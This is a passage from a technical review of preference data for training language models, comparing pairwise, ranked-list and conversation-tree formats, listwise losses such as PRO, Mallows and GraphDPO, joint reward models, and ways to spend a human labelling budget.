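| LLaMA 30B, supervised | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, reinforcement learning | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Falcon 40B, base | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked threads | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
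| Falcon 40B, mixed datasets | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Reinforcement learning raised LLaMA's Vicuna rating by 89 points. On the usual Elo scale, that corresponds to beating the supervised version about 63% of the time. On the other benchmarks, its understanding score rose by half a point, its OpenAI Evals score hardly changed, and its HumanEval score fell by a quarter.

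Kilcher and colleagues conclude that models trained on their data consistently outperform the base models. The table only weakly supports this, because Pythia's understanding score fell slightly and the LLaMA comparison is between a fine-tuned 30B model and a base model more than twice its size.

### Human-written and model-written replies

Reinforcement learning gave OpenAssistant less uniform gains than Ouyang and colleagues had reported for InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is partly because of who wrote the ranked replies. InstructGPT's contractors ranked samples from the supervised model that reinforcement learning then adjusted. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked messages written mostly by other volunteers, because the project was already collecting those rankings for quality control.

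This could matter because the reward model must later score a language model's replies. Two volunteers' answers about a dying houseplant may differ in effort, spelling and knowledge, whereas two samples from one model are usually equally fluent and may differ only in a false detail. A reward model that has mainly learned to penalise careless writing would give both samples similar scores. The penalty in reinforcement learning keeps the language model close to its starting point, but even at that point the model writes differently from the people whose replies the volunteers ranked.

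The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with InstructGPT does not test it, because the two projects also differed in their base models, labellers and prompts. Kilcher and colleagues planned to check it by ranking samples from their own supervised model.

A later experiment also used human-written replies and found little gain from DPO. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, trained Llama 2 7B on Stack Exchange answers to programming questions. They devised two measures of agreement with the community's preferences, PrefHit and PrefRecall. Supervised fine-tuning scored 24.3% on PrefHit and 81.3% on PrefRecall, pairwise DPO 25.0% and 81.3%, and listwise DPO 25.7% and 80.7%. Other preference methods gained more from the same answers, and the team's own reached 36.6% on PrefHit, so larger gains are possible with human-written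 replies. The experiment had no matching set of model-written answers, so it does not show whether DPO would have done better with those.

If human authorship is the problem, it is separate from the tree format. A tree can hold model-written replies, and the flat Reddit and Stack Exchange datasets consist of human-written ones.

### Learning only from the top-ranked threads

One of the Falcon models trained only on the top-ranked threads. Its Vicuna rating of 1192 was 82 points above ChatGPT's, yet it solved far fewer programming problems (0.09 against 0.72) and did much worse on OpenAI Evals. The version that also trained on other instruction datasets had a lower Vicuna rating but did better on every other test. The model evidently learned from good example conversations to write replies that judges liked, which is a different skill from solving problems.

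Guanaco, a family of chatbots trained on top-rated paths through OpenAssistant's trees, shows a similar strength in chat. *QLoRA* (2023) describes these models and introduced the method used to train them, which fine-tunes large models while storing their weights in 4 bits. With GPT-4 as the judge, the version with 65 billion parameters reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Based on human ratings, it had a 30% chance of beating GPT-4, the best result for an open chatbot at the time. Such scores depend on the judge, however. On individual examples, GPT-4 agreed only weakly with the majority of human annotators, with a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

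Both models are far behind current ones. Their training used the ranks only to select examples, so neither model learned from comparisons between replies, and a flat file of the same conversations would have produced the same models.

None of these results isolates what the tree format adds. The OpenAssistant models differ from their base models in everything the dataset supplied, including the prompts, the writing and the selection. The two Falcon versions differ in whether they used other datasets, so comparing them does not show the effect of selecting by rank. Training one model on the top-ranked threads and another on an equal number of random threads from the same trees would test selection more cleanly. Testing the format itself would require randomly assigning volunteers to either build trees or compare replies to unrelated prompts, giving both groups the same number of hours, and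 training the same model on each group's data.

### Early listwise methods and the problem of ties

Experiments on ranked lists offer better control, because the replies and the judge stay the same while the training method changes. Two early methods, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) and LiPO, are still common baselines. Both train the language model directly on ranked lists, but *Follow the Winners* (2026) explains that their losses differ. PRO maximises the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking. LiPO weights each pair by how much it contributes to a measure of ranking quality. Yang, Zhao and colleagues use a similar weight:

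$$\delta_{ij} = (G_i - G_j)\left(\frac{1}{\log(l_i+1)} - \frac{1}{\log(l_j+1)}\right)$$

Here $G_i$ measures the quality of reply $i$, and $l_i$ is its position in the ranking. For equal gaps in quality, a pair in positions 1 and 2 gets 5.3 times the weight of a pair in positions 3 and 4. This concentrates training on the top of the list, where mistakes matter most to a user who sees only one reply.

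In the Stack Exchange experiment, PRO raised PrefHit from the supervised model's 24.3% to 30.3% but lowered PrefRecall from 81.3% to 66.1%. A newer test uses tasks with checkable answers. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters and ranked them by correctness. GSM8K contains school mathematics, MATH-500 contains competition problems, and APPS tests programming. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

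| Training method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the best and worst solution | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

DPO used only one pair from each list of eight, so the listwise methods had much more training data. Even so, PRO gained less than two points on GSM8K and showed no clear gain on the other tests. LiPO gained more than two points on both mathematics tests.

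One reason may be that mathematics solutions are either right or wrong. The Plackett–Luce loss requires a strict order, so if three of the eight solutions are right, those three have to go in an arbitrary order, as do the five wrong ones. Four of the seven steps in the loss then compare only wrong solutions.

GraphDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, avoids this by comparing each solution only with strictly worse ones. With $g_i$ for the DPO score of solution $i$, its loss is the average of the following term over all solutions that beat at least one other:

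$$\ell_i = -g_i + \log\Big(e^{g_i} + \sum_{k \text{ worse than } i} e^{g_k}\Big)$$

The example has three terms, each comparing one right solution with the five wrong ones. The scores in the table come from the version without reference solutions. A version that also trained on them did slightly better.

Some of GraphDPO's lead may come from other training details. With only two solutions per problem, its preference loss reduces to ordinary DPO, yet that version scored 88.8% on GSM8K, while the DPO baseline, which used the best and worst of eight solutions, scored 87.1%. The experiment also provides little evidence about long rankings. Even on APPS, where solutions can pass different shares of the tests, only 17.8% of problems had three or more levels of quality among eight samples from the base model.

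### One pair, several pairs or a ranking

For open-ended requests, a reward model can rank the replies. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) used Llama 3 8B Instruct to write five replies to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts and a separate reward model to rank them. A full ranking of five equally good replies is worth 5.4 independent comparisons by the measure in the previous section, so training on more than one pair per prompt should have a clear advantage.

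Tang and Feng tried two listwise losses. One is the Plackett–Luce loss, applied either to the best reply alone or to the top two in order. The other comes from the Mallows model, which assumes a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. In this model, the better of two replies is preferred with the same probability however large the gap between them. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with or without a correction for length. Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical problems, and Tang and Feng used two judges to score the replies.

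| Loss and data | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% | 1.5 |
| DPO, pairs from the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | – | 11.5 |
| Plackett–Luce, best only | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 3.5 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 24.9% | 3.5 |
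| Mallows, best and worst | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 27.4% | 1.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% | 3.5 |

Training on the top two with the Plackett–Luce loss gave a raw AlpacaEval win rate 7.5 points higher than DPO on one pair, but a length-corrected rate about a point lower. Longer replies probably explain much of the gain. The lead on Arena-Hard also disappeared when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

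DPO on several pairs did worst and took the longest. Knowing the top two of five replies gives seven pairs, four in which the best reply is preferred and three in which the second-best is. Training on all seven took 7.7 times as long as training on one pair and gave worse results on every test it was given. The cause may be overfitting, which InstructGPT's reward models showed when trained on shuffled pairs. DPO with InstructGPT's remedy, which put all of a prompt's pairs into one update, would be a fairer baseline for the listwise losses.

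Even without a ranking, using only the best and worst replies, the Mallows loss raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 40.2% to 48.7%, two-thirds of the total gain to 53.0%. Longer rankings added no measurable improvement. The win rate was 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the full order, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower positions are noisier because they are harder to judge.

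Results on other base models were also uneven. Compared with DPO, the Mallows loss on the top two raised Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate from 23.3% to 29.6% but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 58.0% to 55.6%.

### Model size and noisy rankings

Wu and colleagues compared DPO on chosen and rejected replies with the Plackett–Luce loss on UltraFeedback's lists of four replies. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well each trained model ordered unseen lists. For Qwen3 8B, the listwise loss raised tau from 0.316 to 0.362, which means the share of pairs in the right order rose from about 66% to 68%. For Qwen3 0.6B, it lowered tau from 0.298 to 0.288.

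They also corrupted the training data by moving a lower-ranked reply to first place. When they did this to every list, tau for the 8B model fell to 0.039 with DPO and 0.103 with the listwise loss, both only slightly better than chance. A false winner spoils any pair in which it is the chosen reply, while the ranking still has the other three replies in the right order.

More replies did not reliably help when the models trained on their own output. In this experiment, the model wrote new replies during training and a reward model ranked them. Wu and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the trained model's replies with the dataset's preferred ones:

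| Replies ranked per prompt | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, ordinary loss | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| 4, ordinary loss | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| 2, best result with the robust loss | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| 4, best result with the robust loss | 10.5% | 28.9% |

The robust loss, which mixes the observed ranking with the model's least likely ranking, helped with both list lengths. With it, lists of four replies did slightly better than lists of two, but the differences between list lengths are small and are reported without error margins.

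### Gains from changing the loss

In the newest comparison, training on rankings worked slightly better than training on pairs, and changing the loss had a larger effect. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, collected replies to UltraFeedback prompts from five models of varying ability. They used a reward model to rank the five replies to each prompt and kept only rankings with clear gaps between adjacent replies. They then trained on either pairs or whole rankings for the same number of steps.

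The test measured the rank correlation between the trained model's per-token probabilities for replies and the reward model's ranking of them. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after pairwise DPO and 0.113 after Plackett–Luce training. On two other models, Plackett–Luce training beat DPO by about 0.005. These differences are larger than the standard errors, but the two methods may use different amounts of computation for the same number of steps. If each step covers the same number of prompts, a Plackett–Luce step processes five replies per prompt, while a DPO step on one pair processes two.

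Haldar and colleagues propose losses that treat training as separating two distributions: replies in their role as the better one, and replies in their role as the worse one. Higher positions get more weight in the first role, and comparisons count for more when the positions are further apart. In the version based on total variation, a measure of the distance between distributions, their weights for five replies work out as

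$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.40\,\sigma(g_1) + 0.26\,\sigma(g_2) + 0.07\,\sigma(g_3) - 0.19\,\sigma(g_4) - 0.54\,\sigma(g_5)\big]$$

where $g_i$ is the DPO score of the reply in position $i$. Training pushes the top three scores up and the bottom two down, with almost no push on the middle reply.

This loss raised the correlation for the 0.5B model to 0.149. The gain over Plackett–Luce was almost three times as large as the gain from replacing pairs with rankings. The new loss also improved the written replies. GPT-4.1-mini preferred them to the base model's 81% of the time for Qwen 1.5B and 55% for Llama 8B, compared with 57% and 49% after Plackett–Luce training.

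The total-variation and Mallows losses are both bounded, so one badly misordered reply has limited influence, which could explain their results. If the model scores the preferred reply 3 points below the rejected one, DPO's gradient is at 95% of its maximum, while the Mallows loss's gradient is at 18% of its own maximum. The smaller gradient helps if the label is wrong, but it also slows the correction of the model's real mistakes.

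Haldar and colleagues, unlike Tang and Feng, found that longer rankings helped in a test on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The replies in their rankings came from different models and differed clearly in quality, so the lower positions probably contained less noise than in a ranking of five samples from one model. They also measured how well the model recovered the order of given replies, a skill that full rankings train more directly than writing good new replies.

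### Reward models that process several replies together

A standard reward model scores each reply on its own, even if a ranking supplied its training data. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built one that takes in the prompt and all the replies as a single text, with a marker between replies. A small network turns the model's internal state at the end of each reply into a score. Training raises the probability of the best of the $N$ replies:

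$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{e^{r_1} + \cdots + e^{r_N}}$$

This is the first step of the Plackett–Luce model, except that each reply's score can depend on the replies before it, because the language model processes text from left to right. Reordering the replies or replacing one can therefore change another reply's score, and scores from different lists are not directly comparable. The team shuffled the replies during training to prevent a bias towards certain positions.

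The model handles questions about images and videos. To compare joint with separate scoring, the team trained two base models of 4 billion parameters in both ways on 73,000 examples. The table shows how often each reward model picked the best reply, in per cent:

| Test | Molmo2, together | Molmo2, separately | Qwen3-VL, together | Qwen3-VL, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies, images (mean of three tests) | 74.9 | 61.4 | 73.2 | 76.6 |
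| Two replies, videos | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| Four replies, images | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| Four replies, videos | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| Mean of all six tests | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

With four replies, joint scoring was better for both base models, by 7 to 11 points. With two replies to an image question, it helped Molmo2 but hurt Qwen3-VL, so the benefit depends on the base model as well as the task.

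Training Molmo2 on full rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss did not help either, and gave a mean of 63.8%, a point below training on the best reply alone. The two losses are identical for examples with two replies, which make up about 65% of the team's full dataset, and this limits how much the results could differ.

The team also used both kinds of reward model to train Molmo2 with reinforcement learning. On WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, the win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scoring and to 55.8% with separate scoring. Yang, Ma and colleagues credit the direct comparison between replies, but joint scoring had also produced the more accurate reward model for Molmo2, which could explain the result by itself.

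With four replies, joint scoring was up to 3.9 times as fast for videos and about twice as fast for images. It is faster because it processes the shared prompt only once. For a prompt of $h$ tokens and $N$ replies of $l$ tokens each, separate scoring processes $N(h+l)$ tokens and joint scoring processes $h+Nl$. If a conversation history has 3,000 tokens and each of four replies has 200, separate scoring processes 12,800 tokens and joint scoring 3,800. With a prompt of 50 tokens, the totals are 1,000 and 850. Joint scoring should therefore help most with sibling replies deep in a conversation tree, although separate scoring can avoid much of the same repeated processing if the software stores the processed history.

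## Spending a labelling budget on replies, prompts or turns

Most of the experiments on rankings and pairs started from replies that somebody had already collected and ranked. A developer who has no data yet must first decide how to divide the budget among more replies to each prompt, more prompts, and more turns in each conversation. Data efficiency can mean improvement per label, per minute of labelling, per prompt or per amount of computing, and the format that looks best on one of these measures can look worst on another.

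### One budget in several units

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of labelling to spend. This budget and the times below are invented. Reading the user's message, reading a reply and writing a follow-up each take a minute. Choosing between two replies takes another 20 seconds, and ranking four takes another 100. An annotator then needs 200 seconds for a pair, 400 for a ranking of four, and 600 for a small tree with two replies to the opening prompt, a follow-up to each, and two replies to each follow-up.

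| Format | Opening prompts | Replies | Training pairs | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 1,800 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Rankings of four | 900 | 3,600 | 5,400 | 3,240 |
| Two-turn trees | 600 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The last column counts a ranking of four replies as 3.6 comparisons, which is its value when the replies are equally good and the developer splits the ranking into all its pairs. Rankings yield the most information per hour, equivalent to 32 comparisons against 18. They also yield the most per generated reply, a rough measure of computing, but the least per training pair, because their pairs overlap. Single pairs cover three times as many opening prompts as trees, but only trees include second-turn comparisons, with 1,200.

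The result also depends on the invented times. If ordering four replies took seven minutes, a ranking would take 12 minutes in all, and rankings would give as much information per hour as single pairs.

### When it pays to read the prompt once

The usual argument for several replies per prompt is that the judge reads the prompt only once. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave this reason in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* for asking people to pick the best of four texts. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings to speed up collection.

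How much reading this saves depends on the lengths of the prompt and the replies. Meta's report on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), gives average lengths in tokens for several datasets, from which one can work out how much a judge reads:

| Data | Prompt and history | One reply | Total with two replies | Total with four replies | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | 336 | 35 | 406 | 476 | 17% |
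| Meta's conversations, opening message | 31 | 234 | 500 | 968 | 94% |
| Meta's conversations, average example | 564 | 234 | 1,033 | 1,501 | 45% |

Naming the best of four equally good replies gives as much information as 1.5 comparisons. For summaries, that is 50% more information for 17% more reading, so Ziegler and colleagues had good reason to use this format. For an opening message in a chat, the judge would read almost twice as much for the same 50%, and single pairs would be the better choice. A full ranking of the four replies gives as much information as 3.6 comparisons, which justifies the extra reading in all three rows unless ordering the replies takes very long.

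The saving in the last row applies only to judges who have not yet read the conversation. Meta's annotators wrote the user's messages, so they already knew the history. A volunteer who enters an OpenAssistant tree halfway down has to read the thread first, after which a third or fourth reply adds relatively little work.

### Llama 2 and the case for more prompts

Meta chose pairwise comparisons mainly because they allowed the greatest variety of prompts, according to *Llama 2*, which leaves other schemes to future work. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between replies from two variants of the model. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way, from conversations that averaged 3.9 turns.

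The estimated cost of this dataset depends on the unit counted. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in Lambert's newsletter, lowers the estimate from about $20 million to about $8 million, or from about $14 to under $6 per comparison, because the first figure came from confusing prompts with turns.

Variety in prompts matters because a reward model has to score replies to prompts that no judge has seen. Ten judgements about dying houseplants are little help in scoring cover letters. But adding prompts of one kind does not always improve results on that kind. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, found that adding more programming prompts to the preference data lowered scores on programming tests. Results from DPO did not improve steadily with more data either, so the Olmo team tuned the mix of prompts within a fixed data budget and treated dataset size as another setting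 to optimise.

Labelling speed also matters, because preference data works best when the replies come from a recent version of the model in training. With a slow format, the model may have changed by the time the labels arrive. Lambert describes a smaller contract as roughly $500,000 of labelling delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. Meta also collected in weekly batches, and gathered new comparisons with its latest model before each round of tuning.

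### More replies against more prompts

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, tested the trade-off directly. They fixed the number of labelled replies at 48,000 or 6,000 and divided them among prompts in three ways. The data came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless pairs, to which they added replies from two other models, Curie and Alpaca. One reward model ranked all the replies and a second one scored the trained models. The table gives those scores for models trained with PRO, the listwise method, or by supervised fine-tuning on the top-ranked reply alone:

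| Model and method | Labelled replies | 2 per prompt | 3 per prompt | 4 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, PRO | 48,000 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| OPT 1.3B, supervised | 48,000 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, PRO | 48,000 | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, supervised | 48,000 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| OPT 1.3B, PRO | 6,000 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 52.3 |
| LLaMA 7B, PRO | 6,000 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 55.3 |

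Training on four replies per prompt, with half as many prompts, gave higher scores than training on two in every row of the table. GPT-4 comparisons of the LLaMA models' outputs also favoured four replies. With PRO, 3,000 prompts with four replies each gave slightly higher scores than 24,000 prompts with two (54.2 against 53.8 for OPT), using a quarter as many labelled replies.

This is weaker evidence against Llama 2's choice than it looks. Supervised fine-tuning, which ignores the order of the replies below the first, gained about as much from longer lists as PRO did. Much of the benefit may come from having a better top reply to imitate, since the best of four usually beats the best of two. The reward models that ranked the data and scored the results both came from OpenAssistant, so they may share biases. The added replies came from different models than the original pairs, and the base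 models are small and old by current standards.

Measuring the budget in labelled replies also favours longer lists. Song and colleagues measure it this way, so a ranking of four replies uses as much of the budget as two pairs but gives three times as many training pairs. A budget of comparisons would be stricter. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) used one, though for test data rather than training data. In its simulations with a fixed number of comparisons, test accuracy better predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of several replies when there were more replies per prompt. The benefit shrank quickly as replies were added, and adding replies did not significantly improve predictions of PPO results.

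When a reward model does the labelling, developers can score hundreds of replies per prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) built DPO pairs from 200 scored samples per prompt and reached the same conclusions with 400. Replies three or four standard deviations above a prompt's average score worked about as well in training as the best one. Past a certain point, then, drawing more samples mostly produces replies about as useful for training as those the developer already has.

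### Labelling time and agreement

Measured times for a single comparison vary widely. Annotators for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, took about 180 seconds per pair. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and the replies long, annotators took 419 seconds.

In the second study, asking annotators to mark the passages they liked and disliked, as well as choose a reply, raised the time by only 9%, to 455 seconds. Each disliked passage yielded another training pair, for an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one. Those pairs are partly synthetic and come from the same two replies, so they are not worth ten separate judgements. But the result suggests that annotators spend most of their time reading and forming an opinion, and that recording more of that opinion takes little extra time.

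Ranking might be cheap for the same reason. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026, written in 2022), Ou, Mayer and colleagues randomly gave 360 people one of six interfaces for judging text summaries and colour-corrected images. Rankings took longer per screen than pairs, but the time per item did not differ significantly, though a real difference may still exist. If the time per item were also the same for four chatbot replies, a ranking would take twice as long as a pair and provide 3.6 times as much information. The paper recommends lists, preferably ones that let people mark ties and show how far apart two items are.

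Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people declare one group of items better than another. Ten experts judging videos of simulated robots recorded 86.7% more preferences this way than when they compared pairs, but found the work more mentally demanding. People can see at a glance that several robots have fallen over, but they have to read long replies one by one.

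That extra demand could lower the quality of the labels. Role-play experts, for example, had trouble ordering five replies. Direct evidence on fatigue over long sessions is scarce, and raw agreement rates are hard to compare across formats because guessing succeeds more often with fewer options. One can correct for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

| Judges and task | Options | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
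|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labellers | 2 | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT's held-out labellers | 2 | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Ziegler and colleagues among themselves | 4 | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues with hired labellers, summaries | 4 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues with hired labellers, sentiment | 4 | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |

After correction for chance agreement, judges who share an understanding of the task seem about as reliable when choosing among four options as when choosing between two. The low figures for hired labellers are similar to the 0.26 for pairs, calculated from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The tasks differ too much to rule out an effect from the number of options, but there is no sign of a large one.

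Agreement also doesn't show whether different formats measure the same preference. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated replies either individually or two at a time. The two sets of ratings implied inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers think that people attend to different qualities when they see replies side by side. A longer list might change what they attend to again, so ranking four replies may be faster than comparing all six pairs but give different results.

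### Choosing which replies to label

A developer can also generate many replies and pay annotators to judge only a few. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) proposes labelling a small subset, such as two replies, chosen for quality and diversity.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, choose the pair with the help of a reward model that learns as the labels come in. For each prompt, 30 models write a reply. The reward model predicts a score $r_j$ for reply $j$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_j$. One of their methods, DeltaUCB, then selects the pair of replies $j$ and $k$ with the largest plausible gap,

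$$(r_j + b\,\sigma_j) - (r_k - b\,\sigma_k),$$

where $b$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Another, DRTS, draws random scores from the range the reward model considers plausible and pairs a reply with a high draw with one that has a low draw. A language model judges the selected pair, and the reward model trains on the result before the next batch.

The team tested ten ways of obtaining pairs for the same prompts. The table shows seven of them, with gains in percentage points over the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The second column of gains is the average after DPO over four tests, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The last column is the accuracy on RewardBench 2 of a reward model trained on the same pairs.

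| Selected pair | Replies judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large Qwen model over a small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more variety, and took about 40,000 pairs to match the original UltraFeedback data. Like best-against-worst pairs, pairs with a wide gap exaggerate score differences under the Plackett–Luce model, but they evidently still worked well in training.

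The active method saves only on labels, as Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge. It generates 30 replies for each of 10,000 prompts, or 300,000 replies, to get 10,000 pairs. Random selection needs only 120,000 replies to get 60,000 pairs. The active method therefore uses a sixth as many judgements but two and a half times as many replies. This is worthwhile when human experts judge the pairs, but doubtful when a cheap model does.

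*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends asking about near-ties, because a judge's answer adds little when the better reply is already clear. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first reply wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one reply wins 90% of the time. In the paper's tests, its methods needed fewer labels than earlier methods to train an accurate reward model.

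The two results partly concern different goals. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, including the close ones, whereas DPO needs clear examples of what to do more and less often. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeltaUCB's wide-gap pairs also produced the best reward model in the table. Real judges may also make more mistakes on near-ties than the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

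The evidence on which prompts to label is also inconsistent. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selected the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts for which predicted preferences between replies varied most. Training with DPO on the human labels for those prompts gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full set. But *AIR* (2025) found that DPO worked better with prompts whose replies varied less in score. The two studies define variance differently, and neither rule seems safe to apply without testing it first.

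A comparison can also use replies to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this with simulated judges. These comparisons trained better reward models than same-prompt pairs when the replies to each prompt were too similar, but made little difference when the replies were varied. People can apparently make such comparisons too. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), they agreed 68% of the time across prompts and 69.5% within a prompt. Cross-prompt comparisons also link the scores of different prompts, which can shift relative to each other under the usual pairwise loss.

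Another option is to use computation to get more training examples from existing labels. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) started with 3,000 labelled pairs and had a model write several reasoned judgements of each. They then paired every correct judgement with every wrong one, so two correct and three wrong judgements gave six training examples. They report results comparable to those of reward models trained on large datasets.

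### Using the strength of a preference

Recording how strong each preference was can add information to a pair without requiring extra replies. Meta's annotators marked their choice on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. In its own test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure.

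Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, infer strength from signals that cost little or nothing, such as how quickly the annotator answered. Fast answers tend to mean strong preferences. Some people are simply faster than others, however, so the method compares response times only within a group, such as the answers of one annotator. It sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and treats that order as a ranking of score differences. If $s_i$ is the predicted difference between the preferred and the rejected reply in the $i$-th comparison, the loss for a group of $k$ comparisons is

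$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_{i+1}} + \cdots + e^{s_k} + 1}$$

This is the Plackett–Luce loss with comparisons in place of replies. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison, ranked last, with a difference of zero. Ranking the real comparisons above it pushes their differences to be positive. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary pairwise loss.

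Suppose an annotator prefers A to B in one second and C to D in three. A reward model that predicts reward differences of 1.7 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.87. If it predicts 0.5 and 1.7 instead, the loss is 1.76, because the faster choice should have the larger difference. The ordinary loss, which ignores response time, is 0.64 in both cases.

Knowing how strongly people prefer one reply to another can replace some comparisons. If they strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C, even though nobody compared them. In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues used response times to measure preference strength and matched the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the response times, so it did come from the information in them. However, the simulated judges made errors in only about 8% of their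 choices, far fewer than the disagreement in real preference data would suggest. Response times for chatbot replies also depend heavily on how much there is to read, so the researchers suggest grouping comparisons by text complexity. They also report gains on language data when they measure preference strength by agreement between annotators, but this requires several labels per pair.

### Comparing trees with pairs at equal cost

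For the same budget, trees cover more turns but fewer opening prompts. Each later comparison builds on a conversation that somebody has already written, but every branch of a tree starts from the same prompt. The trees in the invented budget contain 1,800 different histories, as many as the single pairs, but only 600 opening prompts. They probably cover fewer topics as a result, because a conversation rarely moves to an unrelated topic, such as from a dying houseplant to tax law.

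Song and colleagues use a rough measure of a dataset's variety, multiplying the share of its word pairs that are unique by the square root of the number of prompts. They found that model scores rose in line with this measure. Tripling the number of prompts therefore raises variety by at most 73%. Branches of one tree add to the number of prompts but repeat much of the same text, so each would add less variety than a new opening. Because the measure counts only words, it doesn't capture the value of teaching a model how to continue after a bad reply, which single-turn pairs cannot do.

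No published study appears to have compared trees with separate pairs at equal cost. A fair test needs to assign annotators at random to four groups with equal paid hours: one compares single pairs of replies to new prompts, one ranks four replies to each new prompt, one builds chains that continue only from the chosen reply, and one builds trees that continue from both. The chains are needed because trees might otherwise do better just by containing second turns, even if branching doesn't help. The hours should include time spent writing and checking messages, and all four groups should judge replies from the same model.

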